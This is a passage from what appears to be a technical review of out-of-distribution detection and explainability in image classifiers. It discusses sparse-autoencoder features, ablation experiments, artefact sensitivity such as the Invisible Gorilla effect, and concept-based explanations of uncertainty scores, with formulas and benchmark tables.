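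A stable explanation can still be wrong, so they also replaced the features that SHAP ranked highest with median values. The log-odds moved much more for inputs with low uncertainty, which they interpret as evidence that those explanations were more faithful. The difference may have a simpler cause, because trees tend to disagree most when their average is near 0.5, where the log-odds are close to zero and there is less support to remove. Replacing values with medians also creates artificial inputs, so the test has the weakness that Li and Ting criticise.

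A bigger problem with withholding explanations for uncertain predictions is that the uncertainty must be detected first. Ulmer and Cinà's theorem allows every member of an ensemble to make the same confident prediction for an impossible laboratory value. The estimated epistemic uncertainty is then low, and the user gets an explanation. The rule withholds explanations only when the ensemble members disagree, so it misses inputs far from the training data on which they agree.

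### Interventions inside the network

A defender of the other views can reply that ablation can accurately explain a network's confidence even when that confidence is unjustified. The toy classifier's confidence that a cow on grass is a dog is unjustified, but ablation still correctly identifies grass as part of its cause. The same reasoning applies to the low importance of "Broncos". An engineer needs accurate explanations of unjustified confidence to repair a network.

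An experimenter can also leave confidence out by recording only whether the predicted class changes, but this loses a good deal of detail. The cow still scores 1 and keeps its label when the grass is removed, so the experiment would miss the grass's contribution. Log-odds are usually a better choice. They are a rescaled form of confidence, but that isn't a problem when the aim is to explain confidence.

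Working inside the network doesn't remove the other difficulties. Setting one activation to zero while the rest stay active may create a combination that no real input produces, so the problem of artificial inputs recurs in the activations. Replacing the activation with its value from another real input keeps it within the usual range, but the combination may still be new. Ablating features one at a time can also miss redundant evidence, as leave-one-out did in repetitive reviews.

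No intervention can show by itself that a cow isn't a dog. Feng and colleagues needed crowd workers to show that the shortened questions were unanswerable, and Ming and colleagues knew in advance that their landscapes contained no birds. The third view is therefore a convincing warning against accepting a prediction on an unfamiliar input because its explanation is plausible. If the experimenter knows which inputs are outliers and tests features together as well as singly, the view is much less convincing as a claim that nobody can find out where the confidence came from.

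## Are class-defining features active in outliers that get confident predictions?

If a network classifies outliers by the same features as ordinary inputs, the features that define the predicted class should be active when it labels an outlier with high confidence. If the confidence comes from scale or noise, the logits can be far apart even when those features are inactive. Dietterich and Guyer found class features active in the new objects with the highest logits, but this was in a single network, which detected outliers poorly. Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to check the same thing in vision transformers, and the results so far conflict.

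### Medical images without the features of their class

*When Confidence Lacks Concepts* (Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) reports outliers that get confident predictions while the class-defining features are almost inactive. The paper's detector, CAPS, works on vision transformers that classify medical images. These transformers gather the information they use to classify an image in one vector, the class token. Chhetri and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on that vector in the final layer.

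For each class, they averaged the strength of every dictionary feature over the training images and kept the 20 features with the highest averages. Each feature $i$ has a direction $d_i$ among the network's activations. Adding the directions of the 20 features in the set $I_c$ and scaling the sum to length 1 gives a concept vector for class $c$:

$$v_c=\frac{\sum_{i\in I_c} d_i}{\bigl\|\sum_{i\in I_c} d_i\bigr\|}$$

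For a new image with activation $h$ and predicted class $c$, CAPS adds a multiple $\beta$ of this vector to the activation, runs the rest of the network and records the change in the predicted class's logit:

$$\Delta z_c=z_c(h+\beta v_c)-z_c(h)$$

A large rise marks an image as an outlier. The idea is that adding more of a class's features does little for an image that already has them.

This works because of layer normalisation, a step before the logits that rescales every activation to the same spread. The logits then depend almost entirely on the activation's direction, not its length. If the activation already points along $v_c$, adding more of $v_c$ doesn't change its direction, so the logit barely changes. But if an activation of length 10 is at right angles to $v_c$, adding 5 units of $v_c$ raises the cosine of the angle between them from 0 to 0.45.

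Chhetri and colleagues also derive an approximation for small $\beta$. Let $\sigma$ be the spread of the activation before normalisation, $n$ the normalised activation, $D$ the number of its entries and $w_c$ the weights for class $c$. If the entries of $v_c$ average zero,

$$\Delta z_c\approx\frac{\beta}{\sigma}\left(w_c^{\top}v_c-\frac{(n^{\top}v_c)(w_c^{\top}n)}{D}\right)$$

The product $n^{\top}v_c$ measures how strongly the class features are already present, but the shift also depends on $\sigma$ and on $w_c^{\top}n$, which is the logit apart from a constant. An outlier with a small $\sigma$ gets a larger shift than an ordinary image even if both are equally well aligned with the concept vector. Good detection by CAPS therefore doesn't prove that outliers lack class features. Measuring how close the activations are to the concept vector is simpler and more direct. On tissue slides,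 the activations of ordinary images were generally closer to it than those of outliers, and the other datasets showed similar trends.

The table gives the AUROC in per cent on three datasets. For endoscopy, the network was trained on three healthy landmarks of the digestive tract, and the outliers came from five other classes. For retinal scans, it was trained on healthy eyes and one disease, and the outliers were two other conditions. For tissue slides, the outliers were two cancer-related tissue types.

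| Score | Endoscopy | Retinal scans | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 51.0 | 51.8 | 92.2 |
| Energy | 63.6 | 83.8 | 93.4 |
| Energy with capped activations | 63.6 | 84.9 | 93.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.1 | 90.2 | 93.5 |
| CAPS | 79.6 | 93.7 | 95.3 |

Softmax confidence was close to chance at telling endoscopy images and retinal scans from ordinary images. The threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images accepted 97.2% of the endoscopy images and 96.4% of the retinal scans. Energy did much better on the retinal scans, so their logits were lower overall even though their softmax confidence was not.

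Capping activations, the remedy from ReAct, added 1.1 points on retinal scans and nothing on the other two datasets. If a few abnormally strong units had made these outliers look familiar, the cap should have helped more. This counts against one version of the second view, but only for networks like these, where layer normalisation already limits how large the activations can get. A cap also leaves weak activations unchanged, so it would not help if many of them together made the outliers look familiar.

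Chhetri and colleagues then showed a clinician the validation images that most strongly activated each class's features, along with outliers that the network had confidently assigned to that class although those features were barely active. The clinician, who did not know which images were outliers, found shared signs in the groups of ordinary images, such as the opening of the pylorus, the opening of the appendix or staining from faeces. The clinician also picked out the outliers and noted that they lacked these signs.

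These cases show that a network can make a confident prediction while the strongest features of the predicted class are nearly inactive. They do not show how often this happens, because Chhetri and colleagues selected the outliers for their low feature activation. They could have found these examples whether class features were missing in 1% of the outliers that got confident predictions or in 90%.

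The clinician's judgement also supports the names of the features more than it supports any explanation of the network's confidence, because a picture of another part of the gut has no pylorus, whatever made the network confident. The 20 features have the highest average activation, but they may not be the ones that decide the class. The list could include a feature that is active for every class and omit a weaker one with a large effect on the logit, so the confidence might have come from class evidence outside the 20.

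### The right features at lower strength

Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, examined outliers without selecting them for low activation and found class features active in them. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the class token of a vision transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs. For each class, they defined the core features as the 5% of dictionary features with the highest average strength. When they compared every pair of the 1,000 classes, the overlap in core features was close to zero except between related categories, such as breeds of cat, so a core feature usually belongs to one class or a few similar ones.

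One group of outliers, wildlife photographs from iNaturalist that the network had labelled "plant pot", clearly activated the core features of plant pots and hardly activated those of rosehips. On average across all classes, outliers from both iNaturalist and a broader collection called OpenImage-O activated the core features of their predicted class far more than those of other classes, but less than ordinary images did.

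The shape of the response differed as well. In ordinary images a few core features were very strong and the rest dropped off quickly, whereas in outliers the activity was spread more evenly. Oh and colleagues built a detector on this difference. They take the $L$ strongest core features of the predicted class, divide each feature's strength by the total to get shares $P_i$ for the image and $Q_i$ for the class average, and compute

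$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{i=1}^{L}P_i\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Dividing by the total discards the overall strength, so the score depends only on the features' relative strengths. An image with every core feature at half its usual strength would score zero and be treated as ordinary.

Some contrast between plant pots and rosehips is expected, because the network computes its label from the same vector that the dictionary describes. An outlier labelled "plant pot" must have an activation that scores higher for plant pot than for rosehip, so some affinity with the predicted class would appear almost regardless of what caused the prediction. The analysis also averages over all outliers with a given label and doesn't separate the confident ones, which are the ones in dispute.

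Still, weak activation of the right features may explain much of the overconfidence. In the toy classifier of dogs and cars, a dog on a lawn scores 6. An outlier with snout, fur and grass at half strength scores 3, but the softmax still gives it a confidence of 0.95, almost as high as for the real dog. A detector that measures feature strength could flag this outlier. Such inputs would explain both the weak core features that Oh and colleagues found and the good results of CAPS.

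### Near and far outliers give different answers

Karmacharya and colleagues compared the whole pattern of active features instead of a selected list. Their detector, SAID, uses four dictionaries per network, each trained on a different layer. Let $s_l(x)$ be the list of feature strengths for an image at layer $l$, and $m_{c,l}$ the average list for the predicted class $c$ on the training set. The score is the cosine similarity between them, averaged over the set of layers $\mathcal L$:

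$$S(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal L|}\sum_{l\in \mathcal L}\frac{s_l(x)^{\top}m_{c,l}}{\|s_l(x)\|\,\|m_{c,l}\|}$$

A low SAID score marks an input as an outlier. Across eight sets of outliers from new classes, SAID reached an average AUROC of 92.4% on a vision transformer, compared with 89.4% for the best of seven other detectors. On ResNet-50, SAID averaged 89.6% and the best other detector 89.3%, but that detector had a slightly lower FPR95.

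The averages cover sets with very different results. The table shows the transformer's results on six of them, in per cent. SSB-Hard and NINCO contain new classes close to those in ImageNet.

| Outliers | SAID, AUROC | SAID, FPR95 | Energy, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | 72.6 | 83.8 | 58.8 |
| NINCO | 87.3 | 47.8 | 66.0 |
| OpenImage-O | 92.9 | 26.9 | 76.5 |
| Textures | 95.3 | 20.2 | 81.2 |
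| iNaturalist | 96.4 | 15.2 | 79.3 |
| MNIST digits | 98.6 | 3.5 | 52.7 |

On SSB-Hard, 83.8% of the outliers resembled their predicted class closely enough to pass a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images. This is expected under the first view, because new objects that look like known ones activate much the same features, and no comparison with the class average can separate the two well.

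The digits fit the second view better. Energy scores barely separated them from photographs, so their logits were at about the usual level, but only 3.5% had a feature pattern similar enough to pass. Something other than the usual pattern of class features seems to have produced those logits.

The two results also limit the third view. On SSB-Hard, a list of active features would look about as plausible for many outliers as for ordinary images, so it would be a poor check on the prediction. On digits, the activations revealed the outliers but the energy didn't, so both measures do not always fail together.

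However, SAID's score is an imperfect measure of class-defining features. It averages over all layers, including early ones that respond to simple patterns such as edges and textures. Karmacharya and colleagues found that the last layer separated NINCO best, but that earlier layers did better on Textures. A digit might differ from a photograph mainly in the early layers and still activate class features in the last one. The cosine also includes every feature, even those that affect no logit. If a digit activated the most important features of its predicted class along with a hundred irrelevant ones, its score would still be low.

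On ResNet-50, however, energy separated SSB-Hard better than SAID did, with an AUROC of 72.1% compared with 64.3%. SAID's cosine ignores overall activation strength, so if near outliers activate the right features too weakly, as Oh and colleagues found, the logits can reflect a difference that SAID does not.

### Can a dictionary of ordinary features describe an outlier?

Chhetri and colleagues and Karmacharya and colleagues trained their dictionaries largely on in-distribution data. The endoscopy dictionary is a partial exception, since it came from a large general collection of endoscopic images. A dictionary describes an activation as a constant $b$, a sum of features and a remainder $r$ that it cannot express:

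$$h=b+\sum_i s_i d_i+r$$

For ordinary images, training keeps $r$ small. Nothing keeps it small for outliers, and the cause of the confidence could lie there.

The two kinds of dictionary may also err in opposite directions. SAID keeps a fixed number of features, 384 out of 2,048 in the transformer's two later layers, so it represents even a handwritten digit with several hundred features learned from photographs. Oh and colleagues also used a fixed number. CAPS instead penalises the total strength of the features during training, so it may represent an unfamiliar activation with few active features and leave a large remainder. This difference in design could explain part of the disagreement between "weakly active" and "nearly inactive".

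Some evidence suggests that dictionaries work less well on unfamiliar images. *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* tested a general-purpose dictionary on CLIP, a network that matches images with text, after fine-tuning CLIP for new kinds of image. The further those images were from ImageNet's, the less accurate the dictionary's reconstructions were, the less specific its features were to classes, and the less accurately the network classified when it worked from the reconstructions. The fine-tuning may account for part of the loss, because the network changed along with the images.

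Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, shows how much information about new classes a score based on known classes can miss. He trained a ResNet-34 on six CIFAR-10 classes and held out the other four as new classes. The maximum logit detected the new classes with an AUROC of 77.6%. A random forest trained on the same last-layer activations, but with labelled examples of new objects, reached 90.5%. With 80 known and 20 new classes from CIFAR-100, the best classifier trained with such examples raised the AUROC from 71.7% to 80.3%. Li and colleagues found a similar result with a linear classifier on larger networks.

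A dictionary trained on known classes may have no feature for the traces that new objects leave in the activations. An image of a new object can leave these traces and still activate class-defining features. Garrepalli suspects that new objects share more features with known ones as the number of known classes grows, until the shared features overwhelm the new ones. If so, ImageNet's thousand classes would make near outliers particularly hard to detect, which agrees with the figures for SSB-Hard.

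An experimenter can test how serious the objection is in a given case by replacing the outlier's activation with the dictionary's reconstruction and running the remaining layers. If the label and confidence stay the same, the dictionary's features are enough to produce them. If the confidence disappears, the explanation also needs the part of the activation that the reconstruction leaves out, and a list of active features would be misleading.

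#### Who decides what a feature means?

In SAID's second test, Karmacharya and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, a vision-language model, whether the name of each of the three most active features at each layer fitted the image. They used 200 ordinary images, 200 images from new classes and 200 with changed appearance. The names fitted ordinary images more often than either kind of outlier, and the gap was wider in later layers.

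The same model had also produced the names, so any misunderstanding could affect both the naming and the judging. The instructions added another bias, since they told the model to reject a name only if it clearly didn't fit. This probably makes the gap look smaller than it is, because leniency hides mismatches and outliers have more of them. A second model or a group of people could have judged the names independently, but the names would still be hard to verify. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* points out that nobody has a true list of the concepts language models use, and the same holds for image classifiers.

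Even a perfect judge could report false mismatches, because a feature's name is based on ordinary images and may be too narrow. If a feature responds to thin bright lines but the training images that activate it most show spiders on webs, GPT-5.5 would name it after spiders. A handwritten digit that activates the feature because it has thin bright lines would then count as a mismatch.

A mismatch also doesn't distinguish between the first two views. If a feature for dog snouts responds to a cow, its name doesn't fit the image, but a class-defining feature has still produced the dog label, as in the first view. The views disagree about how features relate to the predicted class, and the test compares features only with the image. *At the Edge of Understanding* reports a similar result in language models, where unfamiliar prompts, including ones with small typos, activate more "fallacious concepts".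 This result doesn't settle the question either.

### Removing rulers from skin photographs

Editing an image doesn't require a dictionary. In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) studied real artefacts, using 250 skin photographs with rulers and 228 breast ultrasound images with written annotations. They trained ResNet-18 and VGG16 networks only on images without the artefact. They then made a second version of each of the 478 outliers by hand, covering the artefact with pixels from elsewhere in the same image and smoothing the edges. Any difference between the two predictions is due to the artefact or the editing.

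The artefacts sometimes changed the diagnosis and could raise confidence to the level seen on ordinary images. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for telling images with artefacts from ordinary ones. The figures for the cap and DICE are upper bounds because Anthony and Kamnitsas tuned both methods on the outliers.

| Score | Rulers, ResNet-18 | Rulers, VGG16 | Annotations, ResNet-18 | Annotations, VGG16 |
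|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 49.3 | 51.9 | 55.8 | 52.4 |
| Energy | 48.5 | 51.5 | 57.6 | 51.9 |
| Capped activations (ReAct) | 67.2 | 61.5 | 60.2 | 58.0 |
| DICE | 68.5 | 57.7 | 58.0 | 59.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.9 | 72.5 | 77.1 | 72.5 |

Anthony and Kamnitsas offer two explanations, each fitting a different view. A ruler may resemble brightness patterns that accompanied a diagnosis in the training data. Or the network may be confident because the image is far from that data, as in Hein and colleagues' theorem. The edited images show that the artefact affected the prediction, but not which internal features it acted through.

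In the table, capping activations added almost 19 points over energy for rulers with ResNet-18, and DICE added 20. The cap added almost nothing on CAPS's transformers. Strong or scattered activations may therefore matter more in convolutional networks, although the tuning favors the cap in this comparison. The gains were also much smaller for the annotations, at most about 7 points.

These images still show lesions from known classes, so some class-defining features should be active. But the network can reach the right diagnosis for the wrong reason. When Anthony and Kamnitsas discarded the least confident predictions, the network diagnosed a larger share of the remaining outliers correctly only because of the artefact, and the filter would have looked successful if judged by accuracy alone.

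### Keeping only the units that matter for a class

Ahn, Park and Kim (2023), in *LINe*, came closer to an ablation of class-defining features. They worked with single units in the layer before the logits of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. To find out how much unit $i$ matters for class $c$, they estimated the change in the output when its activation $h_i$ is set to zero:

$$\bigl|f_c(x)-f_c(x;\,h_i\leftarrow 0)\bigr|\approx\left|h_i\,\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial h_i}\right|$$

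They averaged this over the training images of the class and called the result a Shapley value, although a true Shapley value averages a unit's effect over all combinations of the other units. If $f_c$ is a logit, the estimate is the absolute value of the contribution that DICE uses, except that LINe averages it over the class's own images.

For a new image, LINe masks the units and weights that matter least for the predicted class, caps the activations and computes the energy. The table shows the percentage of outliers accepted (FPR95), averaged over four sets.

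| Version | Outliers accepted |
|---|---|
| Energy alone | 58.4 |
| Masking of units and weights, no cap | 44.9 |
| Cap only | 35.4 |
| Cap and masking of units | 26.9 |
| Cap and masking of weights | 23.2 |
| Cap and both kinds of masking | 20.7 |

As with DICE, masking what matters little for the predicted class made outliers easier to detect, which supports the second view.

But the best setting on ImageNet removed only 10% of the units and 10% of the weights, so most of what remained was not specific to the class. A harsher setting that removed 90% of both is more informative. With it, the detector accepted 27.6% of the outliers, fewer than with the cap alone. It accepted these outliers using only the few units and weights that matter most for their predicted class, which fits the first view.

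On ImageNet, the important units are fairly specific to particular classes. Only 1.7% of units ranked in the top tenth by importance for more than a fifth of the classes, compared with 24.6% in a CIFAR-10 network. Ahn and colleagues also found that most units were active on ImageNet photographs but fewer were active on textures and wildlife, as expected under the familiarity hypothesis.

LINe still leaves the main question open because it removes all but the important units, whereas the decisive test is to remove the important ones. It also measures energy instead of softmax confidence.

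### The ablation that would settle it

None of these studies removed the class-defining features from confident outliers and recorded the effect on confidence. CAPS added features, SAID and Oh et al. measured them, LINe removed the unimportant ones, and Anthony and Kamnitsas edited the image.

The experimenter would first select outliers from both near and far sets based only on their confidence, say above 0.9, and pair each with an ordinary image that has the same predicted class and similar log-odds. The experimenter would then use separate ordinary images to find the class-defining features, defined as the smallest set whose joint removal eliminates most of the class's log-odds. This avoids choosing features merely because they are often active.

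The next step is to remove the same set of features from the outliers and their partners by replacing each feature's strength with its value in a real image of another class, then measure the fall in log-odds. Removing an equally large random set of active features would serve as a control.

If the dictionary describes the activations that feed directly into the logits, simple arithmetic gives a second check. Let $C$ be the set of class-defining features for class $k$, and let $u=w_k-w_j$ be the difference between its weights and those of the runner-up $j$. Then

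$$z_k-z_j=\sum_{i\in C}s_i\,u^{\top}d_i+\sum_{i\notin C}s_i\,u^{\top}d_i+u^{\top}r+\text{constant}$$

The terms are the contributions of the class-defining features, all other features, and the part that the dictionary cannot express. The constant is the same for every image with the same top two classes.

If the first view is right, removing the set $C$ should lower the log-odds of outliers about as much as those of their partners. If the confidence comes from many faint responses, removing $C$ should have little effect, and the second sum or the remainder should account for most of the gap. If it comes from abnormally strong features, the results should match the first view until the experimenter caps each feature at its highest ordinary value, as happened with the excessive fur in the toy classifier.

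SAID's figures suggest that near outliers would lose most of their confidence and far outliers much less, so an average over all outliers would be misleading. Reporting the results separately for each set would also show what share of confident outliers have class features that are actually inactive, which is missing from the work on CAPS.

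## Do uncertainty scores depend on the same parts of the input as decisions?

The proposed ablation would explain why an outlier gets a confident label, but not a detector's score, which may depend on other parts of the input. A classifier might base its diagnosis on a skin lesion while its outlier detector responds to ink at the edge of the photograph. Researchers check for such differences by computing one attribution for the class and another for the uncertainty score.

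### Two explanations of the cow on grass

With leave-one-out, a feature's class attribution is the fall in confidence without it. The uncertainty attribution uses an uncertainty score $U$ in place of the confidence, with $x_{-i}$ as the input without feature $i$:

$$u_i=U(x)-U(x_{-i})$$

A positive class attribution means that the feature supports the label, and a negative $u_i$ means that it lowers the uncertainty. For the toy classifier's cow on grass, the uncertainty score is the entropy of the two class probabilities, which ranges from 0 to 0.69 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). The attributions in the table use unrounded values.

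| Feature removed | Confidence | Class attribution | Entropy | Uncertainty attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | | 0.19 | |
| Grass | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| Fur | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.37 | −0.17 |

Grass matters most for both. With two classes the agreement is unavoidable, because entropy is a function of confidence. If $d$ is the gap between the logits, $p$ the confidence and $H$ the entropy, the gradients satisfy

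$$\nabla H=-d\,\nabla p$$

so a gradient map of the entropy is the map of the confidence multiplied by a constant. Two such maps will always match, and the match reveals nothing about the network.

With more than two classes, a feature that only separates the less likely classes can change the entropy without changing the confidence. For example, probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.64 nats, while 0.8, 0.2 and 0 have an entropy of 0.50 nats. Energy is even less closely tied to confidence, because it also changes when every logit shifts by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

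Distance-based scores can separate the two attributions completely. Suppose a classifier picks the class with the nearest mean, using the Mahalanobis distance $D_k$ to each class mean $\mu_k$. The difference between two squared distances is

$$D_j^2-D_k^2=2(\mu_k-\mu_j)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h+\text{constant}$$

The term $h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h$ appears in both distances and cancels. A deviation that moves the input equally far from every class therefore does not change the label, but it still increases the distance to the nearest class.

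If the cow has horns, for example, they might activate a feature with no weight in the dog-minus-car score. If that feature averages 0 in both classes with a variance of 0.01, and is uncorrelated with the others, a value of 1 adds 100 to the squared distance. Removing the horns would then reduce the distance without changing the confidence or the entropy. Grass could affect the confidence but not the distance from the dog class. If the grass feature averages 0.5 among dogs with a variance of 0.25, it adds 1 to that squared distance whether grass is present (1) or absent (0).

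A network with a separate output for its uncertainty can base its uncertainty and its prediction on different parts of the input. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026) examines a network that predicts a correction to gyroscope readings and the variance of that correction. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a reference input, gave the highest attribution to the y-axis gyroscope for both outputs. The attributions for uncertainty were only slightly more spread out over time than those for the correction. This suggests that the two outputs depend on similar parts of the input, though they could use different patterns within the same channel.

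### The Invisible Gorilla effect

Anthony and colleagues found that, among artefacts that are hard to detect, most detectors did better when the artefact resembled the region that matters for the classifier's task. Red ink marks, for example, were easier to detect than black ones. If a detector's score were independent of what the classifier looks for, black marks should be about as easy to detect as red ones, or easier on reddish skin. The researchers call the pattern the Invisible Gorilla effect, after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

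Their main networks classified skin lesions as benign or malignant and were trained on images without ink, rulers or colour charts. The lesions were reddish brown on average. With the Mahalanobis score, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. The researchers labelled the artefacts in 11,355 images by colour. The full study covered 40 detectors in 3,795 settings, on seven benchmarks and three network architectures.

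Red and black artefacts might differ in more than colour, so Anthony and colleagues also recoloured the charts without changing their texture. They turned red, orange and yellow charts black, and gave green, blue, black and grey charts the average colour of a lesion. Most detectors still did better on the lesion-coloured versions.

A chest X-ray experiment changed the region of interest instead. Networks learned to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears as a bright area, and the outliers were X-rays with a small added square. Changing the square from bright to dark lowered the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by an average of 6.3%. Anthony and colleagues then trained new networks on images with darkened hearts. With these networks, dark squares were easier to detect, and changing them to bright ones lowered the AUROC by 4.3%.

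On the skin photographs, the effect was larger for detectors that use hidden layers. Their AUROC was on average 7.1 points lower for dissimilar colours than for similar ones, compared with 1.5 points lower for detectors that use the output or the layer before it. Many detectors in the second group did poorly on both colours, so their AUROC had less room to fall, which may explain part of the difference. Across all 40 detectors, those that did better on similar colours tended to show slightly larger drops.

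Detectors based on the output can also be affected. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for ink on pills and metal nuts, where the networks' task was to recognise manufacturing defects.

| Detector | Pills, similar colour | Pills, other colour | Nuts, similar colour | Nuts, other colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 78.5 | 78.3 | 58.8 | 45.3 |
| Capped activations (ReAct) | 83.7 | 80.0 | 59.4 | 45.9 |
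| DICE | 87.6 | 82.6 | 63.5 | 49.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 71.9 | 68.7 | 69.8 | 58.3 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 93.3 | 86.2 | 71.0 | 36.9 |

These figures rest on only 18 pills and 16 nuts with ink, so the differences between detectors are uncertain.

The missed artefacts can reduce the classifier's accuracy, which fell by 20 points on skin photographs with purple ink and by 9 points on those with black ink. Accuracy and detection were only weakly correlated across colours (0.39), so a detector can't be relied on to catch the marks that reduce accuracy the most.

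#### Tracing the effect to high-variance directions

To explain the drops, Anthony and colleagues looked for colour in the networks' activations. They ran a principal component analysis on the training images, which finds perpendicular directions $v_k$ and the variance $\lambda_k$ of the activations along each. Then they measured how well each direction separated artefacts in similar colours from those in dissimilar colours:

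$$I_k=\max(\text{AUC}_k,\,1-\text{AUC}_k)$$

Here $\text{AUC}_k$ is the AUROC for telling the two groups apart by their position along $v_k$, so $I_k$ is 0.5 for a direction unrelated to colour and 1 for one that separates the groups perfectly. In a ResNet-18 trained on the skin photographs, directions with more variance tended to separate the colours better (rank correlation 0.47).

The Mahalanobis distance gives high-variance directions little weight. A deviation of 3 adds 36 to the squared distance if the variance is 0.25, but only 1 if the variance is 9. A large colour change along a high-variance direction can therefore add little to the distance.

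This explains a weak response to black ink better than it explains the stronger response to red. Red ink must deviate more in the low-variance directions to be easier to detect, and the colour analysis doesn't address this. Red ink may activate some of the features that respond to lesions, in combinations that real lesions rarely produce. If so, the detector would detect red ink through the same features that the diagnosis depends on.

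However, the classifier's features can't fully explain these losses, because detectors that run separately from the classifier also lost an average of 6.8 points. Their results varied widely, and one detector based on a diffusion model showed no drop on any of the three skin benchmarks. The X-ray experiment doesn't isolate the classifier's role either, because darkening the hearts changed both the training images and the region the network had to find.

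One of the two remedies Anthony and colleagues tested, randomly varying the colours during training, gave inconsistent results. With strong variation, the nearest-neighbour detector's gap between red and other inks shrank from about 15 points to 10, but another detector's gap widened, and the classifier's accuracy fell by 5.5 points.

The second remedy worked more consistently. They took the five directions with the highest $I_k$ as the columns of a matrix $U$ and removed that part of each activation vector $F$ before computing the score:

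$$F_\perp=(I-UU^{\top})F$$

They chose the directions using colour charts and tested the projection on ink, where it clearly narrowed the gap for several detectors that use hidden layers. But the method requires sample artefacts in both groups of colours, so an engineer must already suspect that colour is the problem.

The result also depends on the layer. With the Mahalanobis score, red ink was easier to detect in most layers of the ResNet-18 but harder in others. A study that used only one of those other layers would have missed the effect.

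### Concepts that explain the label but not the detector

*Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) compares what it takes to explain a classifier with what it takes to explain its detector. Each concept is a direction in a layer's activations, and a person can often name it by looking at the image patches that match it best. The method measures how strongly an image matches each concept. A small network then reconstructs the activations from those scores alone, and the detector and the rest of the classifier run on the reconstruction.

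If the concepts contain everything the detector uses, its performance should not change. *Detection completeness* measures how much of it survives, after subtracting the 0.5 that guessing would achieve:

$$\eta=\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{concepts}}-0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{original}}-0.5}$$

A detector whose AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.82 has a completeness of 0.8. Classification completeness is calculated the same way, using accuracy instead of AUROC. A second measure, *concept separability*, measures how much the concept scores of accepted images differ from those of flagged images. It is the trace $\operatorname{tr}(S_w^{-1}S_b)$, where $S_b$ is the spread between the two group means and $S_w$ is the spread within the groups.

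Choi and colleagues used an Inception v3 network trained on 50 kinds of animals, with photographs of places as outliers. They learned one set of concepts for the classifier alone and another with extra terms that rewarded faithful reconstruction, agreement with the detector's scores, and separability.

| Detector | Classification, classifier's concepts | Detection, classifier's concepts | Detection, new concepts |
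|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.977 | 0.774 | 0.960 |
| ODIN | 0.977 | 0.742 | 0.973 |
| Generalized ODIN | 0.988 | 0.769 | 0.971 |
| Energy | 0.977 | 0.671 | 0.943 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.990 | 0.715 | 0.961 |

ODIN is softmax confidence with temperature scaling and a small perturbation of the input. Concepts that preserved almost all of the classifier's accuracy preserved only between two thirds and three quarters of the detectors' performance above chance. The new concepts worked for both classification and detection. For softmax confidence, they also raised the separability score from 0.69 to 2.76.

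Softmax confidence comes from the same logits as the label, yet its completeness was only 0.774, so a low score does not by itself show that a detector uses different concepts from the classifier. Accuracy depends only on whether the correct logit stays the largest, but a detector also depends on the sizes of the gaps between logits, which an inexact reconstruction can distort. Adding the terms for faithful reconstruction and agreement, without the one for separability, raised completeness for softmax confidence to 0.947. The new concepts also had other advantages, since their training included outliers from a separate collection and, in one comparison for the energy detector, there were 100 distinct concepts, compared with 44 for the classifier alone.

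The individual explanations overlap more with the decision. For images the network labelled "dolphin", the concepts that best separated accepted from flagged images were dolphin-like skin and the wavy surface of the sea. For "collie", they were furry dog skin and an oval dog face. The energy detector accepted one photograph from the outlier set because the photograph, which did contain fur, scored as high for fur as ordinary collies do. The familiarity hypothesis predicts this kind of error.

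In another case, the classifier labelled a horse "collie" and the detector flagged the image as out-of-distribution. The detector had found a real mismatch, since the horse's concept scores were unlike a collie's, but the image was in-distribution and only the label was wrong. Choi and colleagues report that such misclassifications were the most common cause of detector errors.

### Scores designed to come with an explanation

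Some researchers tie the uncertainty score to the decision deliberately. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, train a decoder to reconstruct a patient's data from the network's hidden activations. Their score weights the reconstruction error of each input feature $j$ by its share $\omega_j$ of the class attribution:

$$\sigma(x)=\sum_j \omega_j\,|x_j-\hat x_j|$$

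Each term is one feature's contribution to the uncertainty. For a patient whom the network wrongly predicted to have lung cancer, the total uncertainty was 0.916, of which smoking contributed 0.48. An oncologist commented that a yes-or-no answer about smoking wasn't enough and that the amount mattered.

Wang and colleagues report that their method detects outliers in medical images better than an ensemble does. However, a feature with no class attribution contributes nothing to the score, however strange its value is, so with the toy classifier the score would ignore the cow's horns. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) also links the uncertainty score to the decision, by measuring how much an input must change before the label changes. It counts inputs close to a decision boundary as outliers, so it would miss a confident outlier far from any boundary.

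Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, separate the score from the decision instead. Additional networks recognise properties such as colour and shape, and the detector checks them against rules, for example that a stop sign must be a red octagon. If $\varphi_i(x)$ is 1 when the input satisfies rule $i$ and 0 otherwise, the outlier score is

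$$D(x)=-\sum_i w_i\,\varphi_i(x)$$

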